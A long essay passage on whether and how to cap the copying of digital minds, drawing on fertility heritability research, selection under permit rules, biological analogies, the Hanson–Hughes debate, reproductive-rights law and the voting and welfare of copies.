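Hardin assumed that children resemble their parents in how many children they want. Researchers have tested this in humans, and their results give some idea of how strong the resemblance is.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, added inheritance to the United Nations' population model. The UN assumes that once a country has completed its shift to small families, its fertility fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead assumed that 30 per cent of the variation in family size comes from genes, the middle of a range of 20 to 40 per cent from earlier studies. This share is called heritability, written *h*². If the number of children per woman has mean *m* and variance *V*, their model implies that average fertility changes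 in each generation by

*h*² × *V*/*m*.

The ratio *V*/*m* appears because large families supply more of the next generation. Collins and Page gave family sizes a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Under that assumption, selection adds 0.3 children per woman every generation. By the end of the century, world fertility is 2.21 children per woman in their model and 1.82 in the UN's, and the population is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

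Other evidence suggests a weaker effect, at least for now. Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, used data on mothers and daughters from 40 developing countries. When fertility first began to fall, women with many siblings often had fewer children than other women, because the largest families were the first to cut back. The usual link, in which women with more siblings have more children, returned later, but differences in mothers' family sizes raised the next generation's fertility by only about 4 per cent. Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, found a positive link in 28 developed countries, with no sign that it was still growing. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France, after allowing for social background, the link was only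 half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s.

Genetic studies have not settled how strongly genes influence the number of children people have. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes a search through the genomes of 785,604 Europeans that found 43 regions linked to childlessness or number of children. But *No genome-wide correlations and little shared genetic architecture between reproductive life-history traits* estimated the heritability of number of children at 12.8 per cent in a sample of 4,602 women, with a margin of error too wide to rule out zero.

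Culture can also change faster than selection works. Collins and Page's model implies that fertility should rise once a country has completed the shift to small families. But Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, report record lows in rich countries and think people's priorities have changed. Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026), in *Falling Fertility*, find that people intend to have fewer children, and that the largest contributor is a decline in the belief that they need children for a fulfilled life.

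The most important objection is that inherited high fertility makes a group grow only if enough children keep their parents' habits. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have 1.5 daughters each, but only 60 per cent of the daughters stay in the group or live as it does. The group shrinks by a tenth every generation, even though daughters from large families tend to have large families themselves. A group that loses many members may need very high fertility to grow. The Hutterites are a religious community that opposes birth control. According to Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, the average Hutterite woman had nine children, and the group grew although many members left. At 4.5 daughters each, it could lose 78 per cent of them and still keep its size.

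*Correlations in fertility across generations*, by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, models inherited preferences and cultural influence together. In the model, 80 per cent of people start with a preference for small families, yet large families still take over if children copy their parents' preferences faithfully (*The cultural evolution of fertility decline*). If children sometimes disagree with their parents, fertility falls and then partly recovers (the Royal Society's *A fertile future?*). Low fertility lasts only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing.

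Most doubts about human inheritance concern how imperfectly parents pass on their preferences, and copying removes that imperfection. A copy starts with all of its original's preferences, and if it makes its own copies the next day, those preferences have had little time to change. Human birth rates are a poor guide here because human children often disagree with their parents.

### Keeping unwanted minds from arising

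Bostrom sees two ways to stop selection from changing a population against its members' wishes. The authority can keep unwanted kinds of mind from arising, or it can change which kinds do well.

Bostrom worries mainly about what the minds would be like. He imagines emulations that outsource their abilities to specialist modules, first arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. Minds that keep these abilities for themselves are less efficient and lose out to those that don't. The result may be great wealth with nobody conscious to enjoy it. In a milder version, minds stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive work. Bostrom calls minds that still have friendship, play, art and love "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing.

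Bostrom doubts that such activities would survive as a way to advertise a mind's abilities, as a peacock's tail advertises its health. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need. An auditor could also check a mind's abilities by inspecting it directly. And some displays are pure waste, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs of the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

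Preventing random copying errors should be easy. An owner can compare a copy with its original several times before running it. A 256-bit checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, would miss a random change about once in 10^77 cases. Engineers could also encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any accidental change would stop the machine from working.

But minds also change after they start running, as they learn, grow up, pick up ideas, enhance their abilities and combine modules in new ways. Any of these changes could turn a contented mind into one that wants a million copies of itself. Bostrom thinks that ruling this out might require a society with no experiments, enhancement or reorganisation, which he calls "fossilized" and considers bad in itself. Exact copying would also preserve the wishes of minds that wanted many copies from the beginning. Some people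 alive today would copy themselves freely if they could, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to exclude them all.

He would reserve prevention for clear and specific dangers, such as building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values. A cap that keeps incomes comfortable would also help, because minds with secure incomes can refuse alterations that raise output but risk insanity or changed values. Shulman points out that lineages living at the edge of subsistence will accept such alterations, because one that falls slightly behind can't cover its costs.

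### Changing which minds do well

Bostrom's other remedy is to accept that unwanted kinds of mind will arise but keep them from gaining an advantage. He denies that this would mean propping up the unfit, because being fit means doing well under some set of rules, and societies can choose the rules. Laws and customs already help determine which people and organisations succeed.

A ban on outsourcing would be simple but expensive, because many tasks are done best that way. Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Suppose a mind that has outsourced nearly everything earns 60,000 dollars a year after its running costs, and a eudaemonic mind earns 50,000. A tax of 10,000 dollars on the first removes its advantage, while firms can still use outsourcing for work where it adds more than that. The authority would have to keep adjusting the tax as technology improved. By the earlier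 arithmetic, a leftover advantage of 1 per cent takes more than a thousand generations to matter, so small mistakes would be tolerable if minds lived long. If each generation lasted a day, the authority would have a few years to notice them.

The rules don't have to favour eudaemonic minds everywhere. Robots that own property but feel nothing could benefit eudaemonic minds if they added more to the total wealth than they took. Bostrom cares about the amount of resources eudaemonic minds hold, so a smaller share of a much larger economy could be a gain.

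Bostrom gives three reasons why the state may need to pay for this, even though people who value leisure and friendship can spend their own money on them. Minds that do nothing but work may become powerful enough to rob the others. The eudaemonic minds' own values may change over time. And everyone may want eudaemonic minds to exist in the far future but leave others to pay for them, so that nobody does.

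### Which minds a permit rule favours

Permit rules also affect which kinds of minds become more common. In the formula for inherited fertility, selection depends on the variance in the number of offspring. If each mind may leave exactly one successor and can't sell the right, that variance is zero. A mind that wants a thousand copies leaves one, just like a mind that wants only one. Replacing members early doesn't help a lineage either, because the lineage still holds only one place.

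Some selection remains, since minds that decline to leave a successor drop out of the population. This selection favors only the wish for at least one successor, and it stops once every mind has that wish. But if the authority raffles unused permits among minds that want an extra copy, selection again favors wanting extra copies. Giving the permits to new lineages would avoid that.

Trade in permits fully restores selection. Suppose each mind receives one permit in its lifetime, and one mind in a thousand always buys a second. That group doubles every generation and passes half the population after about ten generations, or 800 years if minds live for 80. Minds that want more copies also have to outbid one another, and the price of a permit reflects what a copy can earn beyond its running costs. Tradable permits therefore favour minds that earn a lot, need little and spend their savings on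 copies instead of on anything they enjoy. These minds resemble the ones Bostrom feared, and they take over without the population ever exceeding the cap.

| Rule | Who gains share over time |
|---|---|
| One successor per mind, no sale | Nobody, except at the expense of minds that decline |
| Lottery among applicants, no resale | Those who apply whenever they can |
| Tradable permits | Those who earn most and spend most of it on copies |
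| Auction open to companies | The most profitable workers |
| Equal income for each lineage, free copying | Those whose members accept the least income |

A compromise would let lineages trade permits until they had doubled their original share of the population. A lineage that began as one mind in a thousand could then never buy enough permits to exceed one in 500. One drawback is that a gifted new lineage couldn't expand beyond this ceiling, however much others valued its work. Traders might also try to evade the ceiling by buying permits through other lineages.

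The one-successor rule also has a gap, because a successor need not resemble the mind it replaces. An employer could pay a mind to choose a successor that works harder and plays less, and after a few such choices, the population might be much like the one an auction would have produced. To prevent this, the authority would have to regulate what successors are like as well as how many there are.

### Voters and inspectors

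A limit can also fail lawfully, if the minds that support it become a minority. Bostrom warns that the more productive minds might use their wealth to influence legislation. They might also outnumber the others. Suppose 40 per cent of voters want looser rules on copying, and their lineages grow 2 per cent a year faster than the rest. They reach half the vote in about 20 years. If the constitution requires a two-thirds majority to change the limit, they need about 55 years, so the requirement can delay the change but can't stop the trend.

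Human politics may already show a weak version of this selection. Fieder, an evolutionary demographer, says in PsyPost's *Left-leaning Americans are driving the U.S. birth decline, new study finds* that political orientation is partly heritable and that fertility differs across the political spectrum. But a party whose voters have fewer children can still win over other voters by persuasion. Copies could also change their minds, and the longer they live before copying again, the more time there is to persuade them.

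Giving each lineage a fixed share of the votes would prevent it from gaining political power by copying itself, but wouldn't limit the political influence of money. A company that stands to gain a billion dollars from looser rules will lobby hard for them, while each of ten billion voters stands to lose a few cents and may not notice. Regulators of human industries also often grow close to the firms they supervise, partly because they hire people from those firms.

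Selection can also act on the inspectors. Suppose data-centre owners complain about strict inspectors, so that each year the authority removes 10 per cent of the strict ones but only 5 per cent of the lenient ones, and fills the gaps by copying those who remain. If 1 per cent of inspectors were lenient at the start, about half would be lenient after 85 years, even if no one took a bribe or decided to relax the rules.

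Shulman's method of restoring officials to one saved state would stop this drift, because every replacement would be as strict as the first inspector. But it would also make that inspector's blind spots permanent, and whoever picked the saved state would have great power over the future. A less drastic remedy is to give owners no say in which inspectors the authority copies. The authority could also test serving inspectors with planted violations and copy only those who report them.

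### How bodies and beehives suppress cheats

A reader's comment on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* compares limits on breeding to the body's control of its cells. Most cells can divide, but they stop before they exhaust the body's resources, and the immune system destroys many of those that don't. The commenter suggests that a society might contain runaway breeding indefinitely if it added layers of control faster than new ways around them appeared.

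Large animals show that control over cells can keep pace with the number of cells. An elephant has roughly a hundred times as many cells as a human, yet about 5 per cent of elephants die of cancer, compared with between 11 and 25 per cent of humans. If each cell were equally likely to become cancerous in both species, elephants would get far more cancer than humans. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or destroy themselves, while humans have one. Damaged elephant blood cells destroy themselves about twice as often as damaged human ones. Across species, larger animals seem to get somewhat more cancer, but much less than their number of cells would suggest, which biologists call Peto's paradox.

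The same arithmetic applies to a cap. If each mind has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of starting a runaway lineage, a population of ten billion will produce an average of ten such lineages a year. Controls that stop 99.9 per cent of them will let through an average of one per century. A population a hundred times larger needs controls that fail a hundred times less often to be equally safe.

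Honeybees show that the members of a group can enforce a limit on one another. Worker bees don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In a colony with a queen, workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs, yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son, because other workers eat the eggs. A queen mates with a dozen or so males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 50 per cent, to a son of the queen 25 per cent, and to another worker's son only about 15 per cent on average. She would therefore gain by laying eggs herself, but even if she lays none, she gains by eating other workers' eggs. Hardly any workers try to lay, since so few of their eggs survive.

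A permit system could copy this arrangement if the authority issued one fewer permit in the next round for every unlicensed mind it found. Cheating by one lineage would then leave fewer permits for the others, which would give them a reason to report it.

Policing by workers has failed badly at least once. In 1990, South African beekeepers moved Cape honeybees into the range of another subspecies. Cape workers can lay eggs that develop into females almost identical to themselves, and the resident workers don't remove enough of those eggs. The descendants of a single Cape worker have since spread from hive to hive as a cloned lineage. They lay eggs and do little work, and the colonies they enter collapse.

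The comparison with minds fails in several ways. These controls evolved over millions of years because bodies and hives without them left fewer offspring. A singleton has no population of rival singletons in which better controls could evolve, so it would have to get them nearly right by design. A tumour also usually dies with its host, and each new animal starts again from a single cell, whereas a lineage of minds that learned to evade a cap could keep what it had learned. Unlike cancer cells, minds could study the rules, hire lawyers and offer jobs to those enforcing the cap. And a body can destroy a thousand healthy cells to be sure of killing one bad one, which no decent authority could do with minds.

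### Hanson's case that weak selection does harm

Hanson thinks people should worry more about too little selection. He argues that a culture can keep sustaining and reproducing itself only if variants that work badly lose out to others. The modern world has few distinct cultures left, and those that adopt harmful norms suffer little consequence, so he expects norms to drift at random and mostly for the worse. His main example is low fertility. He forecasts that the world's population will begin to fall within a few decades and that innovation will then stall. Insular groups such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews double about every 20 years, and he expects them to eclipse today's dominant culture within a few centuries. There are about 400,000 Amish, so at that rate they would outnumber today's world population in under 300 years.

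Hanson considers competition among digital minds the most likely escape from cultural decay. If people could create these minds wherever it was profitable, and the minds could choose their own ways of life, their cultures would multiply and the successful ones would spread. Strong limits on copying would prevent this. He accuses supporters of such limits of accepting cultural decay however much harm it does, and of trusting governments to manage it. He also says that keeping digital minds tied to present human values is like slavery.

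His argument applies most strongly to the safest design, which allows each mind one non-transferable successor. Under that rule, no way of life can spread by raising more successors. A society might hold a harmful belief for a million years because those who rejected it could not grow in number.

One reply, found in Bostrom's paper, is that being fit is different from being worth having. If a plague killed every mammal, its success wouldn't be good. A population of minds that wanted only to clean houses, or only to copy themselves, might be very well adapted. Hanson can answer that a culture has to last before it can preserve anything of value. He is right, but this justifies only enough selection to keep a culture going, which may be much less than a Malthusian economy would produce.

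Evidence from human birth rates is also a poor guide to a capped population of long-lived minds. A human culture that loses interest in children shrinks within a lifetime, but if minds live 10,000 years, only one in 10,000 has to want a successor in any given year to keep the population at its cap.

The historical evidence is also open to dispute. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson doubts the common view that selection will soon raise human fertility again, partly because he sees no sign that selection rescued the declining empires of the ancient world. But historians have found signs that the Roman Empire's population as a whole was roughly stable, even though its elites kept their families small, so there may have been no general fall in fertility for selection to reverse.

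Cultures can also compete without their members multiplying. Minds can move to communities that suit them better and adopt ideas from one another. An authority could fix the total population, let communities live by different rules, and give slightly more permits to those that outsiders choose to join. Bostrom likewise says that a singleton could allow novelty and experiment, since it could still step in if something went wrong. But popularity is an imperfect substitute for survival, because communities might learn to attract newcomers with an easy life that they couldn't sustain.

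Hanson's argument is hardest to answer when applied to the authority itself. Whoever decides which communities deserve more permits belongs to a culture that may also be drifting, and a singleton has no competitor to expose its mistakes.

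## Reproductive freedom and the rights of the minds created

Even a limit that withstood rivals and selection would take a freedom away from anyone who wanted to create a new mind. Human rights law protects a similar freedom for parents. In the United Nations' *Proclamation of Teheran* (1968), governments agreed that parents have a basic right "to determine freely and responsibly the number and the spacing of their children". No earlier global agreement had included such a right, according to *International Conference on Human Rights*, a short history from the UN's population agency, UNFPA.

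Some early champions of the right to choose family size wanted fewer births. *UN Resolution on Human Rights Aspects of Family Planning (1968)* describes how John D. Rockefeller III persuaded 30 heads of state in 1967 to sign a statement calling this choice a basic human right. In the same statement, the leaders warned that unplanned population growth "threatens the world". The statement's supporters seem to have expected that couples would have small families if they were free to decide.

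The proclamation isn't a treaty, and after endorsing it the UN General Assembly cited it only once, on a different subject (Momtaz 2009, *Proclamation of Teheran*). The 1979 UN convention on discrimination against women does bind the states that join it. Article 16 gives men and women "the same rights" to decide how many children to have and when. Read narrowly, this stops a state from favouring one sex but not from limiting both equally. The committee that monitors the convention reads it more broadly and says governments must not limit the decision. China ratified the convention in 1980 and kept its one-child limit for another 35 years.

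All these texts are about human families. The programme that a UN conference adopted in Cairo in 1994 refers to "all couples and individuals" (quoted in Center for Reproductive Rights, 2020). That wording fits a mind that copies itself without a partner better than "parents" does, but it doesn't settle whether a copy is anybody's child. Whether the right should cover copying depends on what it is meant to protect.

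### Which interests copying engages

The legal scholar John Robertson gave a well-known defence of procreative liberty in *Children of Choice* (1994). He argued that the decision whether to have children is central to a person's identity, dignity and sense of what life is for, so the freedom to make it should normally prevail. Anyone who wants to restrict that freedom has to show that exercising it would cause substantial harm. Robertson's principle protects people from interference but doesn't entitle them to assistance. The state could be barred from closing a fertility clinic without having to pay for the treatment, and by the same reasoning it would not have to supply chips to a mind that wants copies.

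Several different interests lie behind this liberty, and copying doesn't engage them all equally.

Bodily integrity matters most for human reproduction, because a state that enforces a birth limit against a pregnant woman has to act on her body, as China and India did. Copying uses nobody's body, so a government can refuse permission without touching the applicant. But inspectors who search a digital mind's computer come close to searching its body. The reproductive liberty Robertson describes also includes the freedom not to reproduce, which supports a strong right not to be copied. Bodily integrity is therefore a better argument against forced copying than against a cap.

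Another interest behind reproductive freedom is raising a child. When Robertson considered human cloning in the late 1990s, he found the case for it strongest where an infertile couple would rear the child. Some humans and digital minds may want to create a young mind and bring it up, and their interest is as serious as any other parent's. A firm that runs a thousand copies of a lawyer has no such interest, because a copy of an adult needs no upbringing.

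People also want something of themselves to continue. A child has half of each parent's genes, while a copy starts with all of its original's memories and character, so one copy may satisfy this wish more fully than any number of children. A second copy adds little, because the first already has all of these. A stored backup is enough to protect against sudden death, and it needs no permit while nobody runs it.

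Some acts that look like reproduction may be survival. Bostrom and Shulman think a person can survive as an emulation. Suppose a dying woman has her brain scanned and only the emulation lives on. The number of minds hasn't changed, and on their view she would die if she were refused a permit. The emulation should count as the same mind under a cap. If her body also survives, there are two minds, and the second needs a permit.

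A company that wants more workers has none of these interests. It can appeal to commercial freedom, but governments restrict commerce for much weaker reasons than they would need to restrict parenthood.

### Conly on the right to a second child

The philosopher Sarah Conly accepts that people have a right to have a child, but argues in *One Child: Do We Have a Right to More?* (2016) that they have no right to as many as they like. She reasons that rights protect the interests a decent life depends on, and that raising one child satisfies the interest in having a family. Control over one's own body doesn't give people a right to more children, she argues, because nobody may use their body in ways that seriously harm others, and she thinks continued population growth would do such harm by damaging the environment. She would use education, incentives and fines to limit family size, but rejects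 forced abortion and sterilisation.

One reply is that having a second child has distinct value. It gives the first a sibling, and some religious parents consider a large family part of a good life. Another is that one extra birth does no measurable harm. Conly can answer that people have a duty to do their share in preventing harms they cause together, as with pollution. A more practical objection, supported by the experience of countries like Thailand, is that schooling and contraception lower birth rates without penalties. Fines on parents also leave their children poorer.

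Most of these replies are weaker for copies. The thousandth copy of a lawyer is nearly identical to the others. A single copier can do serious harm by starting a lineage that grows to billions. Persuasion works only briefly, because the minds that ignore it soon outnumber the rest. Only the complaint about fines is just as strong for copies, if a copy has to share its creator's debts.

Conly's rule doesn't carry over to copying, however, because a copy needs only one parent. If ten billion people formed couples and each couple had one child, there would be five billion children, 2.5 billion grandchildren and so on, and all the later generations together would total ten billion. If every mind had a right to one copy, each generation could be as large as the last, and without deaths the population could grow by ten billion each time. A cap is therefore incompatible with a right to even one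 copy each, but it can still give every mind an equal claim to the places available. With ten billion minds and a million new places a year, each mind would have a one in 10,000 chance of a place each year.

### A baby every few minutes

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any special rule about digital minds by asking whether people would endorse the same rule for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. The garden-debris reactor is a way to apply this test to reproduction. If the reactor made a baby every five minutes, one parent could have 105,120 a year. A thousand such parents would have 105 million, about four-fifths of the number now born worldwide each year. At 10,000 dollars a year for each child, a single year's babies would add more than a trillion dollars to the state's annual costs.

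The test assumes that minds with the same abilities and experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or chips. A limit on digital minds need not be discrimination, because it is based on how fast they reproduce rather than what they are made of.

Bostrom and Shulman compare limits on creating minds to campaign finance laws, which can limit the free speech of billionaires and corporations. A freedom that is harmless at an ordinary scale may need different rules when a few can use it enough to overwhelm everyone else.

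The most disputable premise is that restricting the reactor would be acceptable. Shulman and Bostrom say human societies would probably restrict it, but societies sometimes restrict things they shouldn't. This restriction seems justified, though, because without it the state would soon be unable to support the new babies or anyone else.

The reactor analogy is imperfect because babies are helpless, whereas a copy of a lawyer can support herself from her first day. The analogy is therefore a better argument for requiring creators to provide for new minds than for barring minds that can support themselves. A cap on self-supporting minds needs a further reason, such as the effect of many more copies on wages or elections.

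People forbidden to use the reactor could still have children the ordinary way. A digital mind may have no other way to reproduce, so a ban on copying would be more like sterilisation than a ban on reactors. A quota that gives every mind some chance of a successor is easier to defend than a ban.

Finally, everyone who voted to restrict the reactor would give up using one, but biological humans who restricted copying would give up very little unless they planned to become emulations. Shulman and Bostrom themselves urge caution about privileges for humans, because people have used similar positions to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. A limit would pass the test more convincingly if digital minds had helped to set it.

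### One rule for slow parents and fast copiers

The simplest equal rule would limit every mind to the same rate of reproduction, such as one new mind a year, which is about as fast as a human pregnancy allows. This would hardly affect human parents. But a digital copy is an adult at once and could make its own copy the following year, so ten billion digital minds would become ten trillion in ten years. Childhood and death do much to limit human populations, and a limit on the rate of reproduction would not replace them.

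Allowing one new mind for each death would keep the population steady and treat everyone alike, but it would also restrict human parents. A couple who wanted three children would need someone else's right to add a mind, and if those rights were for sale, the couple would be bidding against companies.

A separate allowance for humans would avoid this, but it needs a better justification than a preference for humans. States already do more for their own citizens than for poorer foreigners, so one might appeal to a duty to favour one's own community. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this duty would also cover digital minds who worked as administrators, advisers or personal assistants. People might have closer ties to them than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

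A fairer exemption would let anyone, human or digital, raise a new mind that took at least 18 calendar years to grow up. The law would have to specify calendar years because a mind running at a thousand times human speed gets through 18 subjective years in under a week. Most of the parents would be human at first, but two emulations raising a digital child would qualify on the same terms. The exemption couldn't stay open forever, since digital parents might never die. If every adult raised one child every 18 years, their numbers would double in that time, but a government would still have decades rather than weeks to tighten the rule.

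### What Hanson and Hughes disagreed about

In a book, the bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's 1994 forecast a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson objected that he had been forecasting, not recommending. Their 2006 emails were published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), one of the earliest published arguments about limiting copies.

Hanson told Hughes that keeping wages high would take population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today" and would prevent most emulations from existing at all. Hughes answered that reproductive controls on emulations would make sense. He argued that reproductive rights have to be balanced against other rights, and that only existing people have rights, not potential ones. On his view, a copy that hasn't been made has no right to be made, but the mind that wants to make it already exists.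 Hughes can justify limiting that mind only by showing that other people's interests outweigh its own.

Hughes also suggested labour laws that would cap the working week at 50 hours, ban drugs and chips that make workers loyal, and reserve at least 30 per cent of an emulation's computing time for its own enrichment.

They agreed that such laws would also reduce numbers. Hughes compared them to laws that sent children to school instead of to work, which made children a cost to their parents and weakened the economic reason for having them. Hanson's lawyer costs 10,000 dollars a year to run. If she can sell only 70 per cent of her time, a full year of legal work costs about 14,300 dollars to produce, so copying stops when the fee falls to that level instead of 10,000. The law improves copies' lives and somewhat reduces their number without requiring permits. More demand for lawyers would still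 bring more copies, so the law doesn't set a ceiling.

Hanson's main doubt was about evasion. He imagined a business that needs 10,000 workers, in a world where a copy costs one dollar a year to run and the legal wage is 100 dollars a year. Hiring legally would cost a million dollars a year. The owner could instead run 10,000 secret copies of himself for 10,000 dollars, and they presumably wouldn't report him. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation keeping wages above ten times their unregulated level. If he is right, the earlier example of copies that earn 50,000 dollars and cost 1,000 assumes a gap five times too large. But his figure was a guess, and the gap a government can sustain depends on how many secret copies its inspectors find.

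Hughes and Hanson also disagreed about whom to help. Hughes wanted to move money from rich to poor. Hanson asked which poor he meant, because the members of a much-copied lineage might be the poorest individuals in the world while the lineage was among the richest. He leaned towards treating copies as separate people, since they would soon diverge. Hughes agreed the problem was serious and admitted he had no settled answer.

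The novelist David Brin, in comments published with the debate, doubted that minds shaped by fast reproduction would share human ideas about it. He compared them to plankton, which would not appreciate birth control. Such minds might think it right to copy themselves whenever they could, and wrong for anyone to stop them. A limit might then burden them far more than a ban on reactors would burden humans. But a strong desire to do something that harms others doesn't create a right to do it. Brin suggested taxing rapid copying, or making the minds' surroundings so complex that a few carefully raised offspring would do better than many quick copies. People who design new minds could also avoid giving them a strong desire to copy themselves.

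### Sharing votes and income instead of limiting numbers

A government could let minds copy themselves but reduce what they gain by it. Under Shulman and Bostrom's voting rule, a mind that copies itself has to share its vote with the copies. A copy made yesterday will vote as its original does, so giving it a full vote would count one opinion twice. The rule may look unfair, because human parents keep their full votes when a child comes of age, but a child grows up with opinions of its own.

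That justification weakens with time. After 20 years apart, two copies might disagree about everything and still have to share one vote. The law could give each copy its own vote after 18 years, but a lineage that made a million copies this year would have a million votes 18 years later. A limit on how many new votes a lineage can gain each year would slow this, but it would make some grown copies wait much longer than others.

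Hughes suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. Suppose there are 99 lineages with one member each and one lineage with a million. The large lineage would have 99.99 per cent of the votes for the chamber of bodies and 1 per cent for the chamber of personalities. If every law needed the approval of both chambers, neither side could use legislation to rob the other. But either side could also block changes to existing laws, so whichever side those laws favoured would keep its advantage. If copying were unrestricted when the chambers first met, the large lineage could veto a cap indefinitely.

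Digital minds could instead have their own territory and elections. They could work in human territory without voting there, much as foreign workers do now. But each territory would set its own rules on copying, and one without a limit would soon outgrow the other.

Shulman and Bostrom consider two ways of paying public income to humans and digital minds without favouring either. As copies multiplied, equal payments to everyone would fall below what a human needs. Payments designed to do the most good would go mainly to the minds that are cheapest to run, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year. A fixed payment to each lineage avoids both results. It also protects biological people without a special rule for them, since anyone who never makes a copy keeps a whole share.

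Limiting copying by withholding public payments harms the copies, who didn't choose how many of them there would be. In 2017 Britain stopped paying most families extra benefits for third and later children, a policy it has since decided to scrap. The researchers Mary Reader, Jonathan Portes and Ruth Patrick found only a small fall in births, so the main effect was to make large families poorer. People who make copies for profit may respond to money more than parents do. But if the copies live on wages, withholding a public payment won't deter the people who make them.

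It would be a mistake to make copies share moral weight as well, so that a thousand copies together counted for as much as one person. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. If so, torturing a thousand copies is about a thousand times as bad as torturing one, but under shared weight it would count as no worse. A group of copies can divide a vote because a vote is a share in a joint decision, but each copy needs its own protection from torture.

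### The status of minds made illegally

Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion of limiting the political power of illegal copies is hard to reconcile with their view that a mind's origin doesn't affect its moral status. They answer that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. But they also say that the most important purpose of their principles against discrimination is to keep digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste". A law that left a large class of minds without votes could produce such a caste.

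Human law has long punished children for how they were born. In many countries, children born outside marriage could not inherit from their fathers, partly because lawmakers wanted to discourage such births. In *Weber v. Aetna* (1972), the United States Supreme Court rejected a Louisiana rule that put these children behind others in claims for compensation over a worker's death. The Court reasoned that penalising the child was unjust and an ineffective way to deter the parent. China's refusal to register children born outside its birth limits was open to both criticisms.

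The charge of injustice is the only one that clearly applies to denying illegal copies the vote. Taking away a child's inheritance does little to deter its parents, because few people conceive a child for what it will inherit. But someone who makes a million voters to win an election wants the votes, so taking those away removes the motive. The copies themselves have still done nothing wrong, so the restriction should go no further than its purpose requires. If lawful copies share their original's vote, illegal copies can share it too, and the law needs no special class for them. Minds designed from scratch have no original, but all those made in the same illegal batch could share a single vote.

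Even a narrow restriction, such as denying the vote to unlawfully created minds, becomes hard to defend if it affects most of the population. With ten billion lawful minds and 90 billion unlawful ones, a tenth of the population would govern the rest. The restriction could expire gradually, with each unlawful mind gaining a twentieth of a vote every year until it had a full vote. That would remove the incentive to make copies to win the next election, but a movement prepared to wait 20 years would still have a reason to make them.

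Giving unlicensed copies full economic rights would discourage people from making them for money. The creator profits only by taking the copies' wages, so the profit would disappear if every copy, lawful or not, could keep its wages and leave its job. Political rights have the opposite effect, so weakening them for unlicensed copies discourages people who want votes. A creator might still profit by designing minds that gladly hand over their pay, which is another reason not to treat engineered consent as sufficient.

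Recent legal work on AI rights concentrates on economic rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, mainly to keep humans safe, because an AI that can gain from trade has more to lose by fighting. However, a mind that can own money and buy computers has what it needs to copy itself, so these rights would make a rule about reproduction more urgent.

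In the A-corp scheme, which Salib and Goldstein later proposed with Arbel, only the corporation has legal rights. If somebody stole a copy and mistreated it, the copy could not bring a legal complaint itself. That would be a serious gap if the copy had interests.

The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* expected that, within ten years of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would support basic protections from harm for them, but only about a third would support civil rights beyond that. If these forecasts are right, the law might protect illegal copies from cruelty but let owners keep the wages the copies earn, so owners would still have an incentive to make more.

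### The lives a cap would prevent

Hanson's moral objection to a cap is that it prevents lives worth living. He told Hughes that he was grateful to those who had created him, and that creating others with good lives is likewise good. He therefore thought that preventing vast numbers of emulations must count against any policy that greatly raised wages, though not necessarily decisively. These lives might be better than human ones. Shulman and Bostrom argue that designers could remove the boredom, hunger and pain that evolution built into people, and that digital minds might get far more well-being from the same resources.

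Many people don't think that adding happy lives makes the world better. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, a cap wrongs nobody by preventing a life. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that if duties are owed only to people who already exist, there is no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, and most people reject that. On a less extreme view, there is no duty to create good lives but a strong duty to avoid creating bad ones. This would support a welfare test for new minds and would be compatible with a cap.

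Even someone who wants the largest possible total of well-being shouldn't automatically favour unlimited copying. Let *z* be the yearly income at which a life is neither good nor bad, and suppose that a life at income *y* has a value of ln(*y*/*z*), so that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If *B* dollars a year are shared equally, they support *B*/*y* minds, and the total value is

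(*B*/*y*) × ln(*y*/*z*).

This is largest when *y* is about 2.7 times *z*. The table shows the result for ten trillion dollars a year if a life becomes worth living at 1,000 dollars.

| Income per mind | Number of minds | Value of each life | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 dollars | 9.5 billion | 0.05 | 0.46 billion |
| 2,718 dollars | 3.7 billion | 1 | 3.7 billion |
| 50,000 dollars | 200 million | 3.9 | 0.78 billion |

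If running a mind also costs 1,000 dollars, unrestricted copying pushes incomes towards the level in the first row, and a moderate cap raises the total about eightfold. But Hanson thinks that emulations could live well on little more than their running costs. If he is right and life becomes worth living at 300 dollars, the best number is as many minds as the money can run, and a cap that kept incomes at 50,000 dollars would lose more than nine-tenths of the total. For anyone who counts lives this way, whether to cap the population depends on how good a life at subsistence would be, which nobody knows yet.

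Unregulated copying might also produce many lives that are much worse than nothing. Giulio Prisco, another commentator on the debate, imagined someone waking from a brain scan as a slave in a data centre, tortured for every mistake, along with millions of copies. He noted that people have practised slavery for profit whenever they could get away with it. If nine lives in ten were worth +1 and the tenth were worth −10, creating a thousand lives would make the world worse by 100. The risk of such lives is a strong reason for welfare checks, but it supports a cap only if there are more new minds than inspectors can check, or if crowding itself makes lives bad.

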